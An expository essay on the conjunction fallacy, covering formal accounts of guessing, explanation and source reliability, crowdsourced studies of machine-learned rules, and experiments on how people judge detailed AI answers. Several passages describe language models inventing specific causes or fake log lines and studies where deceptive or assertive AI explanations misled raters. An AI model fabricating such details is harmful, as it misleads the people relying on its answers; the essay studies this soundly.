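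Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, defend a more precise version of the idea. They ask where Latif will go to law school, given a 38% chance of Yale, 30% of Harvard, 20% of Stanford and 12% of New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess and "not Yale" is a strange one, although "not Yale" has a probability of 62%. They conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they guess, and they score a guess as follows:

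expected value of a guess = P(guess is true) × J^Q

Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out. J is roughly how many times more valuable a complete true answer is than a true answer that rules out nothing. Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which gives four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If 80% of bank tellers like Linda are feminists, the longer guess scores higher whenever J is above 2.44.

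In the website example, J must be much larger for the detailed answer to be better. There are eight possibilities, depending on whether the database ran out of connections, whether Tuesday's update was to blame and whether the payment service was at fault. The short answer rules out four of them and the detailed answer rules out seven, but the added claims have a probability of only 0.3 even if the database claim is right, so the detailed answer is better only if J is above about 25. Dorst and Mandelkern's account therefore predicts that people will be most tempted by added details that are likely to be true. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether a man named Mark was a scientist, and whether he was a scientist who would win a lottery. The more of the 100 tickets Mark held, the more often people judged the combination more probable than his being a scientist.

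People do seem to make this trade-off when asked to guess. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a study in which participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of 12, naming as many colours as they liked. When nine balls were the same colour, most people named only that colour. When the four colours were equally common, almost everyone named all four. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula fitted these guesses fairly well, though a rival theory did better on some boxes.

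Dorst and Mandelkern also answer Tversky and Kahneman's doubt about how people interpret the question. In ordinary speech, people often ask for a guess by saying "What's most likely?", so they get little practice in telling a good guess from a probable one. This plausibly explains how the error arises, but doesn't excuse it when the question really is about probability. Dorst and Mandelkern concede that people who bet on a combination instead of one of its parts are reasoning badly.

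### How much of the event an answer explains

A detailed answer can also be a better explanation, whether or not anyone acts on it. In *Conjunctive Explanations*, Glass and Schupbach ask when it is better to accept two explanatory claims than to accept one and leave the other open. They want a measure that rewards an explanation for making the event less surprising and covering more facts, but penalises claims that contribute nothing. For example, Einstein's theory explains why the sun bends starlight, and adding the claim that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory makes the explanation worse.

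Two simpler measures fail. If the best explanation is the most probable one, a longer explanation can never beat its own part. If the best explanation is the one that makes the event most probable, any addition that helps even slightly is an improvement, however far-fetched it is. Glass and Schupbach adopt a compromise that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968:

goodness = log [P(event given explanation) / P(event)] + ½ log P(explanation)

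The first term measures how much the explanation raises the probability of the event. The second is a penalty, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and it grows as the explanation becomes less probable. Starting from whichever claim is the better explanation alone, adding the other is an improvement when:

P(event given both claims) / P(event given first claim) > 1 / P(added claim given first claim and event)

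The left side is how much the extra claim improves the fit, and the right side is how much it lowers the explanation's probability. In the website example, the result depends on what the engineer wants explained. If the engineer only wants to explain why the site went down, and a database shortage always takes the site down, the left side cannot be more than 1, so adding the update makes the explanation no better.

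Suppose instead that the engineer wants to know why the site failed on Wednesday morning. A database shortage that week had a 10% chance of taking the site down at that time, but a shortage caused by Tuesday's update had a 40% chance, which is 4 times as high. Given the shortage and the failure, the probability that the update was involved is 0.5, so including it makes the explanation half as probable. The longer explanation is still better, because the factor of 4 gained is larger than the factor of 2 lost. If the update had raised the chance only to 15%, a factor of 1.5, the shorter explanation would be better.

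The same check applies to the claim about the payment service. If the claim makes a failure on Wednesday morning no more likely, its gain is 1. It would need a gain above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to improve the explanation, so including it makes the explanation worse. The best answer on this measure names only the database and the update. A rater who prefers the detailed answer to the short one may be right about one detail and wrong about the other.

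Adding a claim to an explanation sometimes barely lowers its probability. Glass and Schupbach imagine that Smith dies of a severe allergic reaction after Jones puts peanut oil in his drink. Adding that Smith had a nut allergy greatly improves the explanation, and the allergy is almost certain given the rest of the story. They see scientists giving both kinds of reason for adding a second cause to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Some argue that an asteroid and volcanic eruptions together explain the varied pattern of survival better than the asteroid alone. Others argue that the impact may have intensified the eruptions, which would make the second cause less of an extra assumption.

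The weight of ½ in the formula is a choice, and with a weight above two-thirds, the short answer would score higher than the one that adds the update, even when the gain is 4. Glass and Schupbach also leave open whether the most explanatory conclusion is the best one to believe overall. Even when the update improves the explanation, the longer answer has a probability of 0.3, half that of the short one. Their argument therefore supports calling the longer answer the better explanation, but not the more likely one.

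### Detail as a sign of knowledge

Detail might also make an answer more believable by showing that its author knows the facts. A colleague who names the update and the faulty component sounds as if they have looked into the failure. Bovens and Hartmann used this idea to defend the conjunction fallacy in 2003, and Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) explained and tested their defence in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*.

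In the model, a reliable source makes a claim only if it is true. An unreliable source makes each claim with a probability of one half, whether or not it is true. The reader doesn't know which kind of source is speaking. After hearing an answer, the reader should believe all of it with this probability:

P(answer is true, given that the source gave it) = p × [r + g(1 − r)] / [p × r + g(1 − r)]

Here p is the answer's probability before anyone gave it, r is the probability that the source is reliable, and g is the probability that an unreliable source would give that answer. The value of g is 0.5 for one claim and 0.25 for two, because an unreliable source is less likely to produce two particular claims than one.

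Suppose a reader thinks Bill has a 10% chance of playing jazz and, independently, a 90% chance of being an accountant, and that any source has a 50% chance of being reliable. If one source says only that Bill plays jazz, the reader should give that claim a 25% probability. If another says that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz, the reader should give the whole claim a 33% probability. The likely claim about accountancy makes the second source seem more reliable, which makes its unlikely claim about jazz more believable.

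This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two probabilities depend on different evidence. Someone who has heard the longer report should still think it slightly more likely that Bill plays jazz than that the whole report is true. Trpin and Hartmann, who treat the fallacy as a real error, also note that people don't commit it when they explicitly consider how reliable the sources are.

The same model applies to the website, with 0.6 and 0.18 as the probabilities the engineer assigns before hearing either answer. The table also includes an unreliable source that names the database half the time and adds the same two details whenever it does.

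| Answer | Probability that all of it is true | Probability that the database claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Detailed, from a source that seldom invents details | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Detailed, from a source that always adds details | 0.40 | 0.71 |

When invented details are rare, including details makes the database claim slightly more believable, though the whole detailed answer is still less likely to be true than the short one. When the source would add the details whether or not they were true, they make the database claim less believable. A reliable source would give them only if they were true, so their presence makes it more likely that the source is unreliable.

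Experiments give little sign that this reasoning causes the fallacy. In *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Jarvstad and Hahn (2011) asked 60 students at Cardiff University how strongly they believed various statements about Bill. The model predicts that adding a third, likely claim to the usual two should produce more errors, and adding an unlikely one should produce fewer. The error rates were 60% with two claims, 60% with an added likely claim and 45% with an added unlikely one, and the differences could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test, because each group had only 20 students and they rated the added "likely" claim as not much better than even. But the model's predictions also failed in further experiments. Making the sources more reliable should have produced more errors, but it did not. People did, however, judge a source's reliability by how likely its statements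 were, so they may well do the same with an AI answer.

Detail in a language model's explanation is, by default, weak evidence that the model knows the cause. Most colleagues who didn't know which update caused a failure would hesitate to make one up, but a language model can easily produce a specific, fluent cause whether or not it has seen any evidence. Its detail is informative only if it gives more detail when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant that has read the company's records might do so, and an engineer could check by comparing its past answers with what happened.

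Developers can also make the style of an answer more informative by matching it to the model's confidence. When researchers did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people's confidence matched the model's actual accuracy more closely than it did with the model's ordinary explanations, although a gap remained.

### Added evidence and added claims

An answer can also contain detail that the reader can check. Suppose the assistant says that the database ran out of connections and quotes the line "too many connections" from the server's log, an automatic record of events. That line appears in 80% of failures caused by a shortage of connections and in 10% of other failures. The odds in favour of a shortage were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Finding the line multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives odds of 12, or a probability of 0.92.

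Suppose the assistant adds only that Tuesday's update caused the shortage, without support. The probability of the database claim stays at 0.6, but the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.3. Both additions make the answer longer and more specific, but only the log line gives the engineer a reason to believe the rest.

The log line does this only if it exists. If the engineer looks for it and doesn't find it, the probability of a shortage falls to 0.25. An engineer who doesn't look has to consider how often the assistant makes up such lines. If it always quotes a real line when there is one, but invents one half the time when there isn't, the quotation raises the probability of a shortage only to 0.71. If it always quotes a line, whether or not one exists, the probability stays at 0.6.

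Evidence for one claim also does not necessarily support the others. With the log line confirmed, the database claim has a probability of 0.92. If the line doesn't show what caused the shortage, the update still has a probability of 0.5 given the shortage, and the two claims together have a probability of 0.46. The essay *Burdensome Details* suggests asking of each detail in a forecast, "Where did that specific detail come from?" In this example, the database claim is supported by the log line, but the update is not.

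Mentioning an unsupported cause can still remind readers of something they know. An engineer who had forgotten that Tuesday's update changed the database settings might rightly think a shortage more likely after reading about the update. The evidence is the engineer's own memory, and it makes the short answer more probable too.

### Whether learning makes the fallacy reasonable

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue much more broadly, in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, that probability theory applies when everyone has the same information and nobody learns anything from the outcomes, as with a fair die. In daily life, people expect to learn from what happens, so they judge an outcome more likely the less it would surprise them, and a combination can be less surprising than one of its parts. Four heads in a row look suspicious, while four heads followed by two tails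 look more ordinary, even though the longer sequence is less probable with a fair coin. Similarly, hearing that Linda is a bank teller suggests she has changed, and hearing that she is also a feminist suggests she hasn't changed much.

To test this, the researchers rewrote the Linda problem so that programmers searched a social media database for certain characteristics and the search happened to return one record. Of the students who read the new version, 39% chose the combination, compared with 64% of those who read about Linda as a person. In a second experiment, 157 students bet on two rolls of a simulated die with four green faces and two red. They could bet that the second roll would be red, or that the first would be green and the second red. In the first round 61% chose the combination, but after 30 rounds 29% did.

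These results show that wording and practice matter, but the argument has several weaknesses:

- Surprise is not the same as probability. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a tennis champion losing the first set is more surprising than her losing the first set and winning the match, yet it would be absurd to bet on the second outcome because it is less surprising.
- Probability theory does not require outcomes to be independent or beliefs to stay fixed. Bayes' rule describes how to learn from evidence, and the conjunction rule holds both before and after the learning.
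- Uncertainty about the die cannot justify the bet. However biased the die is, a bet on a red second roll wins every time the combination does. Students who switched may simply have noticed their mistake.
- Many students continued to make the error in both experiments, even when there was supposedly little left to learn.

Maguire and colleagues call their experiments "mere sketches" that may fit other explanations. Their point about learning is useful mainly as a warning about comparing judgments made before and after seeing evidence. A reader can be more confident in a detailed answer after checking its evidence than in a short answer before seeing that evidence. This breaks no rule of probability, because the reader has learned something in between.

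### Telling a reasonable preference from an error

Testing whether a rater has made an error requires keeping the evidence the same. The rater should see both explanations of the website failure, along with any log lines or records that either one cites, and judge how likely it is that everything in each explanation is true. A rater who then gives the detailed explanation the higher probability has committed the conjunction fallacy. The author's credibility can't justify that rating, because anything that makes the detailed explanation more believable must make the short one at least as believable.

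A rater who obeys the conjunction rule but still prefers the detailed explanation may be overestimating its probability. Suppose the detailed answer would save two hours if true, and the rater gives it a probability of 0.5. The expected saving then seems to be 1 hour, compared with 0.6 hours for the short answer. At the correct probability of 0.18, the detailed answer's expected saving is only 0.36 hours.

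The rater can test their preference for the detailed answer by calculating its probability with the chain formula. If they still want the answer knowing its probability is 0.18, because it would save five hours or its claims are quick to check, the preference is reasonable. If they no longer want it, their original preference depended on overestimating how likely the details were to be true.

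## Crowdworkers comparing short and long machine-made rules

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) asked whether people prefer longer machine-made explanations, and whether the conjunction fallacy could be the reason. They had collected their data by 2017, and the explanations were rules that a program had found in tables of data, not answers from a chatbot.

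They wanted to challenge the common assumption in machine learning that people find simpler rules more convincing. Earlier evidence was mixed. They cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses, a subject they knew little about.

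### What the workers compared

A learned rule has an "if" part, which lists one or more conditions, and a "then" part, which makes a prediction. The program searches past cases for conditions that tend to occur with a particular outcome. One pair of rules came from a table of 8,124 mushrooms:

- If the gills are broad, the stalk is smooth above the ring, there is one ring and the spore print is brown, then the mushroom is edible.
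- If the mushroom smells of anise, then it is edible.

A rule's coverage is the number of cases that match it, and its accuracy is the share of those cases it predicts correctly. Both of these rules are 100% accurate for the mushrooms in the table. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried to pair rules with similar accuracy and coverage, so that neither would be objectively better.

The paired rules did not always match closely in coverage. *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models* (Kliegr, 2017), a thesis on the same experiments, lists all ten mushroom pairs. The longer rule covered more mushrooms in seven pairs and the same number in the other three. In the pair above, the longer rule covers 18% of the mushrooms and the anise rule covers 5%. A rule with more conditions can cover more cases if its conditions are common. The workers did not see these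 coverage figures.

The other pairs were about traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose subjects that people would understand without being able to tell which rules were right. For example, one rule predicted a low risk of traffic accidents in Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006.

The researchers recruited workers in the United States, Britain and Canada through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them seven cents per judgment. For each pair of rules, workers said which was more plausible and whether their preference was strong or weak, or chose "no preference". In the instructions, the researchers defined "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable", and told workers that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct.

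The researchers began with a quiz to exclude careless workers. Each question paired two rules with the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was "no preference".

### Whether longer rules seemed more plausible

The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs:

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
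| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Kendall's tau measures whether workers' preference for a rule grew with its length advantage over the other rule. Ignoring ties, it takes every pair of judgments and subtracts the share in which the judgment with the larger length advantage showed the weaker preference from the share in which it showed the stronger one. A tau of 0.37 therefore means that the stronger preference went with the larger length advantage in 68.5% of pairs and with the smaller one in 31.5%. A tau of 0 means no relationship.

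Workers favoured longer rules for cities and mushrooms. In the other two subjects, the correlation between rule length and workers' preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The mushroom correlation was the highest, but it came from only ten pairs, so a few unusual rules could have affected it considerably. The analysis also treated the 250 judgments as independent, although they came from just 84 workers. In six of the ten pairs, the shorter rule had only one condition, and Kliegr suggests some workers dismissed such rules as too simple. The traffic result is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because some traffic pairs contained rules of equal length.

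Workers may also have been responding to one convincing condition rather than to length. The researchers asked other workers how strongly each condition pointed to the predicted outcome. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule with the single most relevant condition, with a tau of 0.31. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. When Kliegr adjusted for this, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for cities and was no longer clearly different from zero. For mushrooms, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

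Familiarity might have had a similar effect, since a longer rule is more likely to mention something a worker recognises. The researchers used the links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, but found no clear relationship between familiarity and plausibility.

### Screening questions about "and"

Workers who misread "and" as "or" would think each added condition made a rule apply to more cases. To test whether this misreading explained the preference for longer rules, the researchers gave a second group the same pairs and added harder questions to the quiz.

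One of these questions compared two rules that both predicted good film ratings. The first applied to religious horror films based on children's books, and the second to American LGBT-related films in English. The researchers expected workers to prefer the second rule, because they assumed that no religious horror film could be based on a children's book.

| | Cities, original quiz | Cities, harder quiz | Mushrooms, original quiz | Mushrooms, harder quiz |
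|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and plausibility | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Workers who failed the quiz | 11% | 31% | 13% | 44% |

With the harder quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference. The drop in preference for mushrooms is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for their conclusion comes mainly from the cities.

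But the harder quiz may have changed who took part as well as what they understood. It showed workers the correct answers with explanations, which could have taught them what "and" meant. It also excluded everyone who failed, and those people may have been generally less careful or less comfortable with numbers. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) cites evidence that people who are worse with numbers commit the conjunction fallacy more often. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a group that received the same teaching but excluded no one.

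Kliegr doubts that a better understanding of "and" explains the whole change, because nearly all the correlations in the study fell, including ones that had little to do with the word. For cities, the correlation between plausibility and the most relevant condition fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Learning what "and" means gives people no reason to stop caring whether a condition is relevant. Kliegr suggests that the questions may have had an unforeseen side effect, such as leading workers to look for contradictory conditions instead of judging how believable each rule was.

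The rules were also hard to misread, because their wording already required a film or city to fall into all the listed groups "simultaneously".

### Showing accuracy and sample size

In the third experiment, the researchers showed workers how well each rule had performed. They used the film pairs, which differed most in accuracy and coverage. One pair was:

- If a film is in English, then its rating is bad. This was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%.
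- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, then its rating is bad. This was right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%.

A rule's accuracy had no relationship with its plausibility when workers could not see the accuracy, but the correlation was 0.24 when they could. The number of films had no clear effect whether it was hidden (correlation −0.07) or shown (−0.08).

Ignoring the number of films can make a longer rule look better than it is. In the pair above, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points for the shorter rule and 13 for the longer one, so the longer rule's one-point advantage is almost no evidence that it is more accurate. Longer rules can often fit a small group of cases very closely, so people who look only at accuracy will tend to favour them, even if the rules would do worse on new cases.

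### Why a longer rule is not a longer claim

None of these experiments shows that workers committed the conjunction fallacy, because a condition in the "if" part of a rule limits the cases to which the prediction applies rather than adding a claim about what happened.

Suppose 100 websites run out of database connections and 70 of them go down. Of the 100 shortages, 40 happen at peak hours, and 38 of those 40 take the site down. The rule "if the database runs out of connections, the site goes down" is right 70% of the time. Adding "at peak hours" to the "if" part makes the rule right 95% of the time. Adding "outside peak hours" instead makes it less accurate, because only 32 of the other 60 shortages, or 53%, take the site down.

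The conjunction rule would apply only if "at peak hours" were part of an explanation of a particular failure, because the phrase would then add a claim about what happened.

If a rule is taken to hold without exception, adding a condition cannot make it less likely to be true. In one pair of mushroom rules, the shorter rule predicted that a mushroom was poisonous if it had a green spore print. The longer rule added five more conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills. If every mushroom with a green spore print is poisonous, then so is every mushroom that also meets the other five conditions. On this reading, a worker who judged the shorter rule more likely to be true would break the laws of probability.

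Only two of the ten mushroom pairs were nested even in their "if" parts. In the other eight, each rule had at least one condition that the other lacked.

Kliegr and colleagues blur the difference between conditions and claims in one of their own examples. They compare a rule with two independent conditions to one with three, giving each condition a probability of 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.64 for the shorter rule and 0.51 for the longer one, so they call the longer rule less likely. But these figures are the probability that a case meets all the conditions, not the probability that the prediction is right when it does.

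The question that workers answered was also ambiguous. "Plausible" could mean "reasonable" as well as "probable", and the instructions did not require anyone to check the facts. Workers who chose the longer rule may have thought it looked more carefully reasoned. The study is therefore better evidence about which machine-made explanations people find acceptable than about which ones they think are probably true.

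### Remedies that the researchers proposed

Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty biases that might affect how people read learned rules, and suggested ways to reduce them. They took most of their suggestions from psychology experiments on other tasks and say that the remedies need further testing. The most relevant ones are:

- **Clearer wording.** Write each condition as a full statement, use "and also" instead of "and", or draw the rule as a branching diagram.
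- **Counts.** Give the number of cases as well as percentages, and show a margin of error for the accuracy.
- **Reminders.** Remind people how to combine probabilities, since this has reduced the conjunction fallacy in experiments.
- **Importance of each condition.** Show how much each condition contributes to the prediction, list the strongest first and remove those that add nothing.
- **Written reasons.** Ask people to explain why they accepted a rule, and let them revise their choice later.

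The film experiment casts doubt on one of these suggestions. Its workers saw how many films matched each rule, as the review recommends, but gave that number no clear weight. A margin of error might work better because it shows how uncertain a small sample makes the accuracy figure, but the experiment did not test this.

Removing unnecessary conditions from a rule is easier to justify than deleting a doubtful claim from an AI answer, because the claim may still be useful to someone who can check it. In the example about green spore prints, the five extra conditions changed neither the rule's accuracy nor its coverage, so a program could delete them without losing anything.

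### The missing experiment with nested AI explanations

A search of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, found no experiment since January 2024 that asked people how probable nested AI explanations were. The search did not cover psychology or medical journals, so one may exist.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives a conjunction problem to an AI model instead of to people. The closest human study the search found was *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which participants decided whether to agree with an AI system's judgments of claims. They followed the system's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they also reported using its explanations more often when it was right (55.5% versus 48.1%).

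The kind of explanation had no measurable effect on participants' confidence or trust, but some participants said that comparing an explanation with the evidence helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

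## Studies of people judging detailed AI answers

Researchers have run many experiments in which people judge AI answers, although none of the ones that follow asked how probable two nested answers were. They therefore can't show how often raters commit the conjunction fallacy. They do show how well people notice false details, and how extra text affects what people prefer and believe. What each study can reveal depends on its design:

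| Design | What people judged | Were the answers nested? | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers plant errors in long and short answers | Which answer is better | No | Whether length makes up for false claims |
| Researchers vary the tone of answers | Whether an answer contains errors, and how good it is | No | Whether style hides errors |
| Researchers add an explanation to a bare verdict | Whether the verdict is right | Yes | Whether extra claims make a verdict more convincing |
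| Researchers analyse records of past choices | Which answer is better | Seldom | Which qualities preferred answers tend to have |

The third design comes closest to testing the conjunction rule, because "this headline is false because the company denied it" includes the claim "this headline is false" and adds another. But the participants judged only the headline, and a good reason can justify more confidence that it is false, as the line in the server's log did for the database claim.

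### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some contained mistakes in English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

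On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so "expert" refers to their education, not special knowledge of the subjects.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points by winning. The gap between two ratings predicts how they would do against each other, with a win worth 1 and a tie worth one half:

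expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The ratings for the answers in good English were:

| Factual errors | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

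Crowdworkers rated the long answers with several major errors above the short correct ones, by 1025 to 970. Those ratings predict an average score of 0.58 for the long answer in a head-to-head comparison. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, and their ratings predict a score of 0.31 for the long answer.

The experts also disliked short answers. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its score by 121 points among crowdworkers and 133 among experts. Several major errors lowered a long answer's score by 66 points among crowdworkers but 270 among experts. Wu and Aji also analysed the choices by word count and found that experts were less drawn to length than the crowdworkers or the AI models they tested, so the similar losses for short answers do not mean that the two groups valued length equally. Both groups still favoured longer answers, and the experts did so despite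 noticing more of the errors.

Experts also scored long answers with one minor error well above short answers with no errors (1137 points versus 1029). That preference may be sensible, since a wrong number in a full answer could do less harm than leaving out half the advice.

The ratings are too imprecise to support fine distinctions. Crowdworkers rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short answers with none, which makes little sense as a judgment of accuracy. The 55-point gap between long answers with major errors and short correct answers is not much larger.

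GPT-4 wrote the long and short answers separately, so they made different claims, and none of these choices violates the conjunction rule.

### Confident wording

An answer can also seem more accurate because of its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In their first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers, and another group rated their quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Since the raters didn't mark the errors themselves, they may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded.

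In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers in which each group found factual errors were:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
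| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and they found the fewest in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on only about 60 answers for each tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

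The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which gave them little reason to spend long on it. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on both answers.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a general impression of an answer can affect judgments of its truth. They sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A good impression may likewise make a detailed answer seem true.

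Raters in these experiments preferred longer answers, but only until the answers became repetitive. The experiments did not vary length separately from content, so the longer answers may have been better for reasons other than length.

### Reasons added to a verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged news headlines and 610 judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The verdicts were sometimes wrong.

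The regression results imply the following average ratings:

| Statements | Right verdict alone | Right verdict with reason | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Wrong AI verdicts misled people even without a stated reason. When neither verdict came with a reason, people rated false headlines 0.71 points higher on average after a wrong verdict than after a right one. Adding a reason to the wrong verdict raised the average rating by another 0.25 points. Reasons also made wrong verdicts on true headlines more misleading, but they had no clear additional effect for trivia.

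Danry and colleagues checked whether each AI verdict followed logically from the reason given for it. For false headlines, wrong verdicts were less convincing when they didn't follow from the reason. This suggests that at least some participants considered the reason's content and not just its presence. Participants who thought they knew more about a headline's subject were no harder to mislead. They believed false headlines somewhat more when the AI gave a reason for calling them true.

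The participants changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, although the two kinds did not differ significantly in word count. Honest explanations may have had less effect partly because people who have already judged a headline correctly have less reason to change their rating when the explanation agrees with them.

Reasons might help more when people can compare them with the evidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw facts about the person, such as age and education, along with a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some got no explanation, and the others got one in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The AI's predictions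 were right about 70% of the time.

None of the explanations measurably changed how often people made the right decision. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. Further analysis suggested that explanations made people follow wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, which would explain why following the AI more often did not improve their decisions.

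Extremely persuasive explanations did not further increase people's reliance on the AI, although all three styles were similar in length. The researchers think people may have found the exaggerated language unconvincing. People also took longer to decide after reading it.

In the headline study, explanations could introduce new claims that participants had no easy way to check, whereas in the prediction study participants could see the facts that the AI was interpreting. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that people reading an AI's answer in daily life seldom get straight away. Even so, explanations did not help them work out when to trust the AI.

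### Longer and shorter explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of an AI's explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People were asked about the answers' correctness, so the result is hard to explain by their enjoying the detail or finding it useful.

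As with the headlines, people were judging the answer and not everything in the explanation, so this is not the conjunction fallacy. But the extra confidence is unjustified if an explanation's length is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A small experiment suggests that length may not affect trust so simply. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether AI answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test were correct. Eight answers were right and seven were wrong. Each gave step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion in 42 to 150 words.

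The researchers divided the answers into short, medium and long, and estimated how often people would judge them correctly:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Right answers | 72% | 81% | 80% |

People caught the most mistakes in medium-length answers. But there were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, and each answered a different question, so the mistakes in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. The estimates are also uncertain, with 95% ranges of 36% to 71% for medium-length wrong answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

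The researchers created the wrong answers by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a participant could catch a mistake by noticing that the conclusion did not follow. False details in an otherwise consistent explanation create no such mismatch, and a reader usually has to know or look up the facts to catch them.

### Records of people's choices

Large collections of past choices show what people prefer outside a designed experiment. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons between answers to questions that call for a detailed response, drawn from Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Chatbot Arena and an earlier research project. For Reddit and Stack Exchange, the researchers inferred preferences from votes, assuming that people preferred a later comment if it had a higher score than an earlier one.

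Jahan and colleagues then scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 comparisons on nine qualities, mostly with automatic tools. They fitted a model that used the differences between the two answers' scores to predict which one people had preferred. A larger positive weight means that a quality counted more in an answer's favour:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
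| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Coherence and completeness mattered far more to people's judgments than factuality, and specificity mattered even less than factuality. This does not fit well with the idea that people just prefer specific claims. They seem to have wanted coherent answers that covered the whole question. Zemla and colleagues' study of explanations on Reddit supports the same interpretation.

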